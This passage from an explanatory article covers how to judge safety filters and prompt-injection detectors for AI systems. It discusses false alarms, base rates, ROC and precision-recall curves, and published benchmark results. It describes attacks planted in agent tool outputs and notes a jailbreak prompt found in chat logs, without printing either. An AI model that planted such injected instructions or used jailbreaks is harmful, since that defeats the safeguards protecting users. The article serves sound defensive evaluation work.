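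OpenAI's model would still let through more than half the dangerous queries, so it isn't the better medical filter. Its precision is also uncertain, because it depends on whether the model flagged one or two of the thousand harmless questions. But a buyer who ranked the guards by benchmark accuracy would put it last and wouldn't learn that it raises the fewest false alarms.

### Accuracy on harmful prompts alone

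Some claims of high accuracy come from tests with no harmless prompts. In *AEIOU*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) present a filter for image generators that works inside the text encoder, the component that converts a prompt into numbers for the image model. They claim "over 95% accuracy across all datasets", and their results for each dataset support this. But all ten columns of those results cover only harmful prompts, some from real users and some from automated attacks.

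On a test set that contains only harmful prompts, accuracy equals sensitivity, so a filter that flagged every prompt would score 100 percent. The formula for the ceiling on the false-alarm rate would require dividing by zero. This is the only case in which accuracy gives no information about false alarms.

The label can be misleading. In the same comparison, a rival filter, a free NSFW text classifier, scored 100 percent on prompts from the forum 4chan, while AEIOU's standard version scored 98 percent. But the classifier also raised false alarms on 35 percent of the harmless prompts.

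On a test set that includes harmless prompts, Wang and colleagues report that AEIOU's standard version has a sensitivity of 98.33 percent, a false-alarm rate of 0.85 percent and an accuracy of 98.95 percent. Judging by the rival filters' rates, about a quarter of the prompts in that set were harmful. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, AEIOU's precision would be about 10 percent, which is still much better than most of the filters above. However, the harmless prompts were easy to classify, because they were captions of ordinary photographs and the researchers had removed every caption that contained a sensitive word.

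### F1 and balanced accuracy

Researchers who know that accuracy can mislead often report F1 instead. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low. In terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

The F1 formula leaves out the harmless prompts that the filter correctly passes. A filter therefore cannot get a high F1 by letting a large harmless majority through, and one that never flags anything scores zero. On natural traffic, the base-rate problem shows up clearly in F1. At one harmful prompt in a thousand, the example filter has an accuracy of 95 percent but an F1 of only 3.7 percent.

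But researchers rarely calculate F1 on natural traffic. F1 includes precision, which depends on the share of prompts that are harmful, so the same filter has an F1 of 95 percent on a balanced test set. The problem is worse when most of the test prompts are harmful. If 90 percent are, a filter that flags every prompt has an F1 of 94.7 percent.

El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) report a real case close to this in *DiffGuard*. They trained text filters for image generators and tested them on a set that included prompts from an automated attack. One version had an F1 of 0.95 but flagged 45 percent of the harmless prompts. Its other results imply that about 85 percent of the set was harmful, so a filter that flagged every prompt would have had an F1 of 0.92. When the researchers cleaned up the prompts before testing, for example by removing punctuation, the false-alarm rate fell more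 than twentyfold, to 2 percent, while F1 rose by four points, to 0.99.

F1 can also rank filters in a misleading order. For most of the rival filters on XSTest, Islam and colleagues list precision and sensitivity but no false-alarm rate. Assuming the usual 450 prompts, the missing rates follow from the counts:

- **Llama Guard 3 (8B)** caught 160 harmful prompts and raised about 8 false alarms, a rate of 3.2 percent. Its F1 is 87.0 percent.
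- **RLShield (Llama-2-7B)** caught 193 and raised about 29 false alarms, a rate of 11.6 percent. Its F1 is 91.5 percent.

If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, Llama Guard 3 would have a precision of 2.4 percent and RLShield 0.8 percent. RLShield has a higher F1 because it catches more harmful prompts, but its users would see far more false alarms.

Balanced accuracy removes the effect of the mix. It is the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, so it stays the same whatever share of the test set is harmful, as long as the two rates do. Filters that flag everything or nothing both score 50 percent. Since it equals ordinary accuracy on a balanced set, the ceiling becomes:

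false-alarm rate ≤ 2 × (1 − balanced accuracy)

A balanced accuracy of 95 percent thus limits the false-alarm rate to 10 percent, whatever share of the test set was harmful. It still combines misses and false alarms into one number, so the cautious and jumpy filters have the same score. It also weights a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity equally, although in the example's million prompts the first is 10 harmful prompts and the second is 9,990 harmless ones.

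### A detector that watches the image take shape

Accuracy also depends on the threshold, so the ceiling holds only for the threshold the tester used. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides an example with a detector that checks images while Stable Diffusion is generating them, rather than checking the prompt or the finished image. This image generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps (50 in the paper's experiments). At each step, it predicts the noise in the unfinished image. The detector uses the prediction at step 5 and can stop the process if the picture appears to be turning into NSFW content.

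The researchers built two balanced tests. The first has 647 openly harmful prompts in seven categories, such as violence, self-harm and sexual content, and 647 ordinary photo captions. The second has sexual prompts, including versions disguised by five attack methods, and an equal number of captions. The detector's accuracy was 90.96 percent on the open prompts and 93.94 percent on the disguised ones. The headline result is the average, 92.45 percent.

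For the open prompts, the accuracy limits the false-alarm rate to 18 percent. The researchers also report that 10.45 percent of the openly harmful prompts got past the detector, averaged across the categories. If that was the miss rate, the false-alarm rate was probably nearly 9 percent, and precision with one harmful prompt in a thousand would be about 1 percent.

Yang and colleagues also report false-alarm rates directly, but at a different threshold, set so that the detector caught 95 percent of the harmful prompts. The rate was 26.12 percent for the open prompts and 7.44 percent for the disguised ones. The first figure can exceed the 18 percent ceiling because the detector has to flag more prompts overall to catch more of the harmful ones. A deployer who lowered the threshold to reach 95 percent sensitivity could no longer rely on the published accuracy, and precision would fall to about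 0.4 percent.

The effect can be much larger. The researchers tried a smaller classifier with three layers instead of five, and its accuracy on the open prompts was 50.15 percent, no better than chance. But when the threshold was adjusted to catch 95 percent of the harmful prompts, it flagged only 16.07 percent of the harmless ones, fewer than the version they chose. Its accuracy at that setting would have been 89 percent. The smaller classifier separated the two kinds of prompt quite well, but its original threshold was in the wrong place.

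### What model cards disclose

Developers who share models on Hugging Face usually describe them on a model card, a page with the model's purpose, training data and test results. For many free filters, the card is the main evidence a deployer has. Cards vary greatly in how much information they contain about false alarms.

Marqo's *Model card for nsfw-image-detection-384* reports an accuracy of 98.56 percent, a typical headline figure, although the model classifies images rather than prompts. The test set had 10,000 NSFW images and 10,000 safe ones, so the false-alarm rate was at most 2.9 percent. If one image in a thousand were NSFW, precision would be at least 3.4 percent. The accuracy and class mix alone do not narrow either range further.

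The model card by eliasalbouzidi for a small version of DiffGuard gives an accuracy of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.974. El Khader and colleagues describe the project's test set as 40,241 prompts, 40 percent of them NSFW. If the card's results come from that set, the accuracy implies a false-alarm rate of at most 3.3 percent, or about 4 percent if the accuracy was rounded up from 97.5 percent. Exact values for accuracy, F1 and the share of NSFW prompts would determine the false-alarm rate, but with these rounded figures it could be anywhere from zero to about 3.6 percent.

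The calculation does work for *DistilRoBERTa-nsfw-prompt-stable-diffusion*, a prompt filter whose developer trained and tested it on an even split of safe and NSFW prompts. Its accuracy is 0.91981 and its F1 is 0.92005. On 10,000 prompts split the same way, the filter would make about 802 errors. The F1 formula implies that it would catch about 4,614 of the 5,000 harmful prompts, so about 386 of the errors would be misses. The other 416 would be false alarms, or 8.3 percent of the safe prompts. On traffic with one harmful prompt in a thousand, about 1 percent of the prompts it flags would be harmful.

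A filter with an accuracy above 95 percent can also miss much of the harmful text. Void10's *Content Moderation Model* lists an accuracy of 95.19 percent for a filter that detects abusive and threatening text, with a precision of 74.88 percent and a sensitivity of 60.16 percent. Together, these figures imply that about 8 percent of the test set was toxic and that the false-alarm rate was about 1.8 percent. The filter missed 40 percent of the toxic text. A filter that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of 92 percent, only three points lower.

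The most informative of these cards is hfmlsoc's *ncii-guard-v02*, which describes a filter that detects requests to undress or sexualise a person in a photograph. It lists the missed prompts and false alarms at nine thresholds, for a test of 980 prompts of which 70 were harmful. At the default threshold of 0.5, the filter missed 10 harmful prompts and flagged 9 of the 910 harmless ones, so its accuracy was 98.1 percent and its false-alarm rate 1 percent. At a threshold of 0.935, it missed 12 and raised 3 false alarms. The false-alarm rate fell by two thirds, to 0.33 percent, while the accuracy rose only to 98.5 percent.

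A deployer could easily misread even this card. hfmlsoc warns that at the higher threshold "roughly one in twenty flagged prompts is a false positive". That is correct for the test set, where 7 percent of prompts were harmful. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about four in five flagged prompts would be false positives.

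## Separating a detector's ability from its threshold: signal detection theory

A filter's error rates depend on how well its scores separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and on where its operator sets the threshold. On the test used for the ncii-guard-v02 model card, the same filter raised 9 false alarms at one threshold and 3 at another. A buyer who sees results for two filters, each at a single threshold, can't tell whether one is better or just set to flag more prompts.

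Signal detection theory measures a detector's ability separately from its threshold. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to pick electronic signals out of noise. Green and Swets (1966) set it out for psychologists in *Signal detection theory and psychophysics*, and psychologists used it to study how people detect faint lights and tones. Swets then spent decades applying it to practical diagnosis, from X-rays to weather forecasts.

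### Two sets of scores and one threshold

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the idea with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. In its example, healthy eyes have pressure readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. If a clinic treats every reading of 30 or more as positive, it will miss some diseased eyes and alarm some healthy patients. Lowering the cutoff to 25 would catch more disease but alarm more healthy patients. Only a test with less overlap between healthy and diseased readings could reduce both errors at once.

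A prompt filter's scores work the same way. The less the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap, the better the filter can tell them apart. The threshold only determines how readily the filter labels a prompt harmful.

Swets and his co-authors also give figures for a radiologist reading mammograms. If she orders further tests whenever the chance of cancer is above 5 percent, she might catch 80 of 100 cancers and order unnecessary tests for 20 of 100 healthy women. If she lowers the threshold to 2 percent, she might catch 95 of the cancers but test 50 of the healthy women. Her skill at reading X-rays is the same under both policies. Which policy is preferable depends on how common cancer is and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

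### d-prime and the ROC curve

The simplest version of the theory assumes that harmless prompts' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that harmful prompts' scores follow another with the same spread but a higher average. Take the standard deviation as the unit and put zero at the average harmless score. The average harmful score then lies at d′, pronounced "d-prime". If the threshold is at c, the two rates are:

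false-alarm rate = Φ(−c)

sensitivity = Φ(d′ − c)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The function z undoes it, so z(0.95) is 1.645 because 95 percent of the curve lies below 1.645. Applying z to both lines and subtracting removes c:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

The threshold cancels out, so d′ should be the same wherever the operator sets it. The radiologist's d′ is 1.68 under the strict policy and 1.64 under the lenient one, almost unchanged, although the share of healthy women she flags rises from 20 to 50 percent.

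The same algebra gives the sensitivity at any false-alarm rate:

sensitivity = Φ(d′ + z(false-alarm rate))

Plotting this for every possible threshold produces the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. It runs from the bottom left, where the filter flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. A filter that flags prompts at random gives a straight diagonal line between those corners, and a better filter's curve bends closer to the top left.

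Researchers often boil the curve down to the area under it, which they abbreviate as AUROC or just AUC. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The difference between two such scores averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, so under the normal model:

area = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

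Filter scores run from 0 to 1 and often bunch near the ends, so their distributions are far from normal. The model can still apply, because it requires only that some order-preserving transformation of the scores would make both distributions normal. Such a transformation leaves the ROC curve unchanged, since the curve depends only on the order of the scores.

The theory's founders deliberately left prevalence out of these formulas. *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy* (Swets, 1986) traces the use of accuracy as a score to an 1884 evaluation of tornado forecasts. A critic pointed out a year later that a forecaster with no skill could score very well when tornadoes were rare. A measure that doesn't depend on prevalence avoids this problem, but predicting how many alarms will be right still requires knowing the prevalence.

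### The example filter at stricter thresholds

The filter in the running example catches 95 percent of harmful prompts at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Its d′ is therefore 1.645 + 1.645, or 3.29, and its area is about 0.99. If the normal model holds, raising the threshold has these effects on a million prompts of which 1,000 are harmful:

| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Precision |
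|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 83% | 832 | 9,990 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 579 | 999 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 33% | 334 | 100 | 77% |

The same filter can therefore produce alarms that are 98 percent wrong at one threshold and mostly right at another. Moving from the threshold in the top row to the one in the third removes about 49,000 false alarms but misses 371 more harmful prompts.

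If the threshold is set at the average harmful score, the filter catches 500 harmful prompts and raises about 500 false alarms, so about half its alarms are correct. No threshold lets this filter keep the 95 percent sensitivity with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. Achieving both would require a filter with a d′ of about 4.7.

### Where the normal model fails

The lower rows of the table are extrapolations. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, one harmless prompt in 20 scores above the threshold, and a modest test can check that proportion. At 0.01 percent, only one in 10,000 does, and the table is based on the assumption that the bell curve still has the right shape that far into the tail.

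Swets says flatly that data do not support even the assumption of equal spread. In a companion article, *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks* (1986), he collected measured curves from experiments on vision and memory, from experiments with pigeons, and from fields such as medical imaging and lie detection. When both axes show z values, the equal-spread model predicts a straight line with a slope of 1. The measured lines were straight, but their slopes mostly ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Four observers looking for a flash of light had slopes between 0.71 and 0.89. A slope below 1 means that the scores of real signals are more spread out than those of noise.

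Swets gave the common measures letter grades. Accuracy got a D because it implies a curve of the wrong shape, d′ got a C because it fixes the slope at 1, and measures that let the slope vary got a B.

Slope has a large effect on a filter for rare harm. The next table shows how three hypothetical filters perform at stricter thresholds if each follows a straight line. All three start by catching 95 percent of harmful prompts at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

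| Slope | Area under the ROC curve | Sensitivity at a 0.1% false-alarm rate | Sensitivity at a 0.01% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.986 | 82% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.990 | 58% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 0.989 | 30% | 7% |

All three filters are consistent with the same published pair of error rates. The area under the ROC curve differs little among them, and it is lowest for the filter that performs best at both strict settings.

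Even the assumption of straight lines may be too optimistic for prompts. Most harmless prompts are plainly harmless, but a few, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, look a lot like harmful ones. They give the harmless scores a heavy tail, meaning more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. Suppose that one harmless prompt in 200 scores just as a harmful prompt would, and that the rest follow the original model. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the example filter would still catch 94.5 percent of harmful prompts, and its area would still be 0.988. A buyer would see almost no sign in these headline figures that sensitivity at a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate had fallen from 58 to about 20 percent. It falls because the threshold must rise far enough to exclude most of the lookalikes.

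### What the whole-curve area leaves out

The ROC curve's horizontal axis shows false-alarm rates from 0 to 100 percent. Rates below 0.1 percent take up one thousandth of its width, so performance there can change the area under the curve by at most 0.001. The area also includes performance at settings where the filter would flag a third or half of all harmless prompts, which hardly any deployer would accept.

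*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) includes simulations of two classifiers with the same area under the ROC curve, 0.8. One tends to rank real positives at the very top, while the other separates positives from negatives better further down the ranking. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the simulated score distributions imply a sensitivity of 32 percent for the first classifier and 4 percent for the second.

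The usual alternative is to fix a low false-alarm rate and report the sensitivity there. The tester sets the threshold so that only 1 percent (or 0.1 percent) of the harmless prompts score above it, then counts the harmful prompts that do. The result describes the detector at a setting someone might use in practice.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* reports both kinds of measure. One of its tests has 384 attacks and 384 ordinary instructions from sources the detectors had not trained on. A simple detector that compares the meaning of prompts had an area of 0.83 and caught 19 percent of attacks at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. A more elaborate hybrid had nearly the same area, 0.80, but caught 2 percent of attacks at that rate.

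### PromptShield and the low end of the curve

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest demonstration on a detector in wide use. Its benchmark for prompt-injection detectors includes two kinds of harmless text, ordinary chatbot requests and the structured requests that applications send to a language model. Attacks appear only in structured requests, because a person typing into a chatbot has little reason to attack their own request. The benchmark has separate training and evaluation parts drawn mostly from different datasets, and the evaluation used about 24,000 examples.

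They first ran PromptGuard, a popular free detector from Meta. At its default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8 percent of attacks and flagged 2.9 percent of harmless texts. If one text in a thousand were an attack, fewer than one in 100 of its alarms would be correct. To bring the false-alarm rate down to about 1 percent, they had to raise the threshold to 0.99988, which reduced the share of attacks caught to 12.8 percent. About one harmless text in 100 still scored above that threshold. PromptGuard's false alarms often scored as high as the attacks it caught, so the distribution of scores for harmless texts had a heavy tail.

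Meta had reported 71 percent detection at a 1 percent false-alarm rate on its own tests. Part of the gap may exist because PromptGuard can label a text as an injection or as a jailbreak, and Jacob and colleagues counted only the injection label as a detection.

They also trained their own detectors on 20,000 examples, starting from several language models. The table shows some of their results on the evaluation part.

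| Detector | Area under the ROC curve | Sensitivity at 1% false alarms | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa version | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% | 0% |
| PromptShield, Llama 1B version | 0.960 | 67.3% | 30.8% | 22.3% |
| PromptShield, Llama 8B version | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

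Among the older detectors, PromptGuard has the largest area under the ROC curve, but InjecGuard catches more attacks at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. PromptGuard is ahead at 0.1 percent, and InjecGuard leads again at 0.05 percent. Jacob and colleagues conclude that InjecGuard is better at low false-alarm rates, but their own figures show an exception at 0.1 percent. When curves cross like this, the ranking can change from one low false-alarm rate to another, so a deployer needs the sensitivity at the rate they plan to use.

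The zero for the DeBERTa version is exact, because so many harmless texts tied for the top score that no usable threshold brought the false positive rate down to 0.05 percent. The area under its ROC curve, 0.976, doesn't reflect this problem.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama version is far better than anything else in the table, but its results don't fit the normal model. It detects 94.8 percent of attacks at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, from which the equal-spread formula predicts about 75 percent detection at a 0.05 percent false-alarm rate. The measured figure is 47.5 percent. If one text in a thousand were an attack, its precision would be about 9 percent at the looser setting and 49 percent at the stricter one, where it would miss more than half the attacks.

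These figures probably overstate the performance of all the detectors somewhat. Jacob and colleagues chose each threshold on the same data they used for scoring, and say that in retrospect they should have used separate data. The strictest column is also based on very few false alarms, since a rate of 0.05 percent would amount to only 12 even if all 24,000 examples had been harmless.

### Fifteen detectors at a 1 percent false-alarm rate

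*Passing the Test You Trained On* applies the same measure to fifteen free detectors and two general language models prompted to act as judges. All of them screen the text that an AI agent gets back from its tools, such as a calendar or a bank's transaction list.

To get tool outputs that were certainly harmless, the study replayed the correct tool calls from two collections of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacker and no language model involved. It then replayed the calls with planted text in place and labelled an output as an attack only if it differed from the clean version. The AgentDojo set has 585 harmless outputs and 432 attacks, and the τ-bench set has 1,533 harmless outputs and 584 attacks. A third set, from the older benchmark BIPIA, has 1,200 harmless texts and 2,435 attacks on emails, tables and code.

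| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Each figure is the sensitivity at a 1 percent false-alarm rate on that set. PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. It appears to be the same detector as InjecGuard in the PromptShield table, since the two gave identical scores on every input. PIGuard also did very well in *BELLS-O*, where it flagged 0.3 percent of harmless prompts. But at its default threshold it flagged 29.5 percent of clean AgentDojo outputs, including a message that only confirmed a password change.

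The normal model also fails to predict how far PIGuard's detection rate falls on AgentDojo at a low false-alarm rate. At the default threshold, PIGuard caught nearly three quarters of the attacks in the matched set and flagged 20 percent of the harmless outputs. These rates imply a d′ of about 1.5. Under the model, a detector with that d′ should catch roughly 20 percent of attacks at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, but PIGuard caught 2.1 percent.

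Training data explains much of the pattern. PIGuard's published training set contains 1,116 complete BIPIA examples, with and without attacks, but none of the attack texts used in the test. It also contains 53 of the 62 attack texts in the τ-bench set, but as short prompts outside any tool output. Training on those texts gave PIGuard no advantage, as it caught 52.1 percent of the outputs carrying them and 55.8 percent of the outputs carrying other attacks. Horizon-Labs was trained on tool outputs with planted instructions, and it did best on both agent sets, although an audit of five of its training sources found none of the attacks from those sets. Detection seems to depend on whether the text around an attack resembles the text in training.

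In the study, giving Sheltron the user's original request as an extra input raised its area under the ROC curve on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91 but cut its detection at a 1 percent false-alarm rate from 20.1 to 9.0 percent. A developer who went by the area would have kept the change. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the result is little evidence of how well Sheltron works as its makers intended.

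At the 1 percent setting, the 585 harmless outputs allow about six false alarms, too few to support any claim about 0.1 percent. The thresholds were also set on the same harmless outputs used for the results, which favours the detectors. The attacks are another weakness, because they are fixed texts not designed to evade a particular detector.

### The dispute over precision-recall curves

The ROC curve is the same whether one prompt in two is harmful or one in a thousand. Some researchers therefore prefer the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity (also called recall) as the threshold moves. A filter that guesses at random has a precision equal to the prevalence at every threshold, so this baseline precision drops as harmful prompts become rarer.

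Saito and Rehmsmeier use simulated classifiers and real genes to argue that a good-looking ROC curve can mislead readers about how reliable a classifier's positive results are when negatives far outnumber positives. At one threshold, a simulated classifier catches 500 of 1,000 positives. It raises 160 false alarms with 1,000 negatives and 1,600 with 10,000. Its precision falls from 76 to 24 percent, but its point on the ROC plot doesn't move.

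They then re-tested several programs that search for microRNA genes, which produce small regulatory molecules. One test had 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates, a prevalence of 0.8 percent. RNAmicro had the highest ROC area, 0.886, compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder. The order reversed for the area under the precision-recall curve, where MiRFinder scored 0.106 and RNAmicro 0.054. Both of these scores are low, which matters to anyone planning laboratory work on the candidates.

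In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply to a broader claim that had become common in machine learning, that the precision-recall area is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

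Their main argument is mathematical. Put the threshold at each harmful prompt's score in turn and average the results. The two areas are then:

ROC area = 1 − average of (false-alarm rate)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false-alarm rate ÷ flag rate)

Prevalence is fixed for a given test set, so the ROC area and the precision-recall area can rank two filters differently only because the precision-recall area involves dividing by the flag rate. The flag rate is tiny at a strict threshold, so dividing by it makes a false alarm there count for much more. If a harmless prompt is ranked just above a harmful one and a developer corrects the order, the ROC area rises by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but the precision-recall area rises more if the pair is near the top. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the areas should depend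 on which mistakes matter most, not on rarity alone.

They also raise a fairness problem. In a simulation with two groups, 5 percent of one group and 1 percent of the other were positive. Choosing changes to the classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve mostly helped the group with more positives, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it made the classifier worse for the other group. On four real datasets the effect was mild and sometimes absent, though it grew with the difference in prevalence between the groups. For a prompt filter the groups might be languages, and a developer who tuned for this area could improve the filter mainly in the language with the highest share of harmful prompts.

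The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly defend the precision-recall plot as a way to judge a finished classifier on data like those it will be used on. McDermott and colleagues object to choosing between models by a single area under a curve, but they accept that the plots are useful to people who deploy classifiers. They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are far worse than misses and fairness between groups isn't a concern, and the ROC area when misses are worse, as in cancer screening. But a deployer runs a filter at one threshold, and both areas average over many thresholds the deployer will never use.

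A precision-recall curve is useful only if the test set contains a realistic share of harmful prompts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* includes a test in which 109 of 149 prompts were attacks. A basic word-counting detector had a precision-recall area of 0.95 on that test, higher than its ROC area of 0.90, but random guessing would have scored 0.73, the share of prompts that were attacks. Under the normal model, the example filter has a precision-recall area of about 0.99 on a balanced test set and about 0.5 when one prompt in a thousand is harmful.

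Correcting for this requires no new data. Saito and Rehmsmeier note that every point on the ROC curve corresponds to exactly one point on the precision-recall curve, and Bayes' theorem gives the conversion. If a vendor publishes a filter's sensitivity at false-alarm rates of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent, a deployer can calculate the precision at each rate for any prevalence, provided the filter's error rates stay the same on the deployer's traffic.

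## How common harmful prompts are in real traffic

A deployer needs to know the prevalence of harmful prompts to convert a filter's error rates into precision. The running example uses an assumed prevalence of one in a thousand. Published figures range from one message in 10,000 to nearly two thirds of the images a product generated. They differ because prevalence depends on the harm, the product, the policy that defines a violation, and whether one counts prompts, conversations or people.

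### Prompts, conversations and users

Suppose 50,000 people each send a product 20 prompts in a week, split into five conversations of four prompts on five different days, for a total of a million prompts. As before, 1,000 prompts are harmful, and each comes from a different person. Harmful prompts are 0.1 percent of all prompts, but 0.4 percent of conversations contain one, 0.4 percent of users on an average day send one, and 2 percent of the week's users send one. If the 1,000 harmful prompts came instead from 50 people who sent nothing else, all four shares would be 0.1 percent.

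The share of users who send a harmful prompt also grows with the length of the period measured. If a different 1,000 of the same 50,000 people sent one each week, 8 percent of users would have done so after four weeks, while the share of prompts that were harmful would stay at 0.1 percent.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a similar gap for ChatGPT. In a given week, about 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01 percent of messages do. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15 and 0.03 percent. For suicidal thoughts they are 0.15 and 0.05 percent, although the message count includes implicit signs and the user count only explicit ones. Finding these messages is the same kind of rare-event problem as finding harmful prompts, although they call for care rather than blocking.

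When a few people use a harmful prompt heavily, its share of messages can exceed its share of users. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) published about a million ChatGPT conversations in *WildChat*. Users got free access in return for letting the researchers keep their transcripts. One jailbreak prompt, "Narotica", appears 3,903 times and came from 211 users. Those users were 0.10 percent of all users (counted by IP address), but the prompt made up at least 0.15 percent of all user messages.

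A deployer who counts harmful users instead of harmful prompts must also recalculate the error rates per user. In the example, a harmless user sends 20 prompts a week, and the filter has a 5 percent chance of flagging each one. If the errors are independent, 64 percent of harmless users get at least one false alarm a week. The share of harmful users is twenty times the share of harmful prompts, but precision rises only from 1.9 to 3.0 percent. False alarms probably cluster on certain users, such as novelists, so fewer than 64 percent of harmless users would get one.

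### Measurements from chatbots

The best-known public measurements date from 2023 and early 2024 and mostly cover anonymous users of free research websites. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled opening prompts to a demonstration of Vicuna, an early open model. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran OpenAI's moderation model on a million conversations with Vicuna and 24 other models. Zhao and colleagues used the same moderation model and Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier.

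Two newer sources give figures for commercial products. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied the same two classifiers to 142,808 conversations that people had shared through public links. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot.

| Source | Product and period | Share | Unit | Labelled by |
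|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Vicuna demo, March–April 2023 | 7.1% toxic | opening prompts | people, after a classifier had removed clearly harmless prompts |
| Zheng and colleagues | 25 models on one website, April–August 2023 | 5.4% flagged | conversations, including replies | OpenAI moderation |
| Zhao and colleagues | free ChatGPT access, April 2023–May 2024 | 6.1% or 8.1% toxic | user messages | OpenAI moderation or Detoxify |
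| Anthropic | Claude, April 2025 | under 0.1% romantic or sexual role-play | conversations | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, October 2025 | 0.01% to 0.05%, depending on the risk | messages | OpenAI's detection systems |
| Yan and colleagues | five chatbots, April 2023–October 2025 | 1.3–4.0% or 2.8–5.6% toxic | user messages | OpenAI moderation or Detoxify |

Only the ToxicChat figure rests on human labels. The others depend on automated labels, so they can include false alarms and leave out misses.

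Counting a filter's flags can greatly underestimate how common harmful prompts are, because the filter can miss most of them. On the ToxicChat prompts, OpenAI's moderation model of the time caught only 11.7 percent of the toxic ones, and 84.3 percent of the prompts it flagged were toxic. Counting its flags would have put the toxic share at about 1 percent instead of 7.1 percent. Zheng and colleagues expected their own figure to be too low for the same reason.

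In WildChat, 10.5 percent of user messages were flagged by at least one of the two classifiers, but only 3.7 percent were flagged by both. The researchers checked examples of messages on which the classifiers disagreed and found by hand that most were toxic. If the messages that both classifiers flagged were toxic too, the true share of toxic messages was above 7 percent.

The base rate depends just as much on which harms are counted. Sexual content accounted for 88.5 percent of the WildChat messages that OpenAI's model flagged, and messages flagged for other harms made up only about 0.7 percent of all messages. If those flags are correct, the example filter would have a precision of 55 percent when used to detect every category and about 12 percent when used to detect only the non-sexual ones.

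Even on one website, the share of flagged conversations varied with the model. In the data from Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI's classifier flagged a user's message in 2.3 percent of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 22.8 percent of those with Vicuna-33B. People who wanted sexual content may have picked the model that would write it. Repeated prompts, some possibly sent by scripts, may also have raised the count.

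Among the five chatbots in ShareChat, xAI's Grok had the highest toxicity rate under OpenAI's classifier, at 4.0 percent, and the search assistant Perplexity had the lowest, at 1.3 percent. Claude had the second-lowest rate under that classifier, at 2.7 percent, but the highest under Detoxify, at 5.6 percent. Claude's figures come from only 946 conversations. People are probably less willing to share links to embarrassing conversations, so private traffic could contain more toxic messages.

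Anthropic's figure is far lower partly because its definition is narrow. The company excluded requests to write stories and counted role-play only if the user had sent at least four messages. It also trains Claude to discourage such role-play, and warns that patterns may be very different in products built for companionship.

False alarms alone could account for both companies' smallest figures. The *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that human raters agreed with the automated label for conversation type in 84.3 percent of cases. This overall rate doesn't show how often the labeller wrongly reported sexual role-play, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would be enough to produce the whole figure. A false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent would be enough to produce OpenAI's estimate of 0.01 percent of messages. OpenAI says it has to tolerate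 some false alarms to catch a useful share of cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially.

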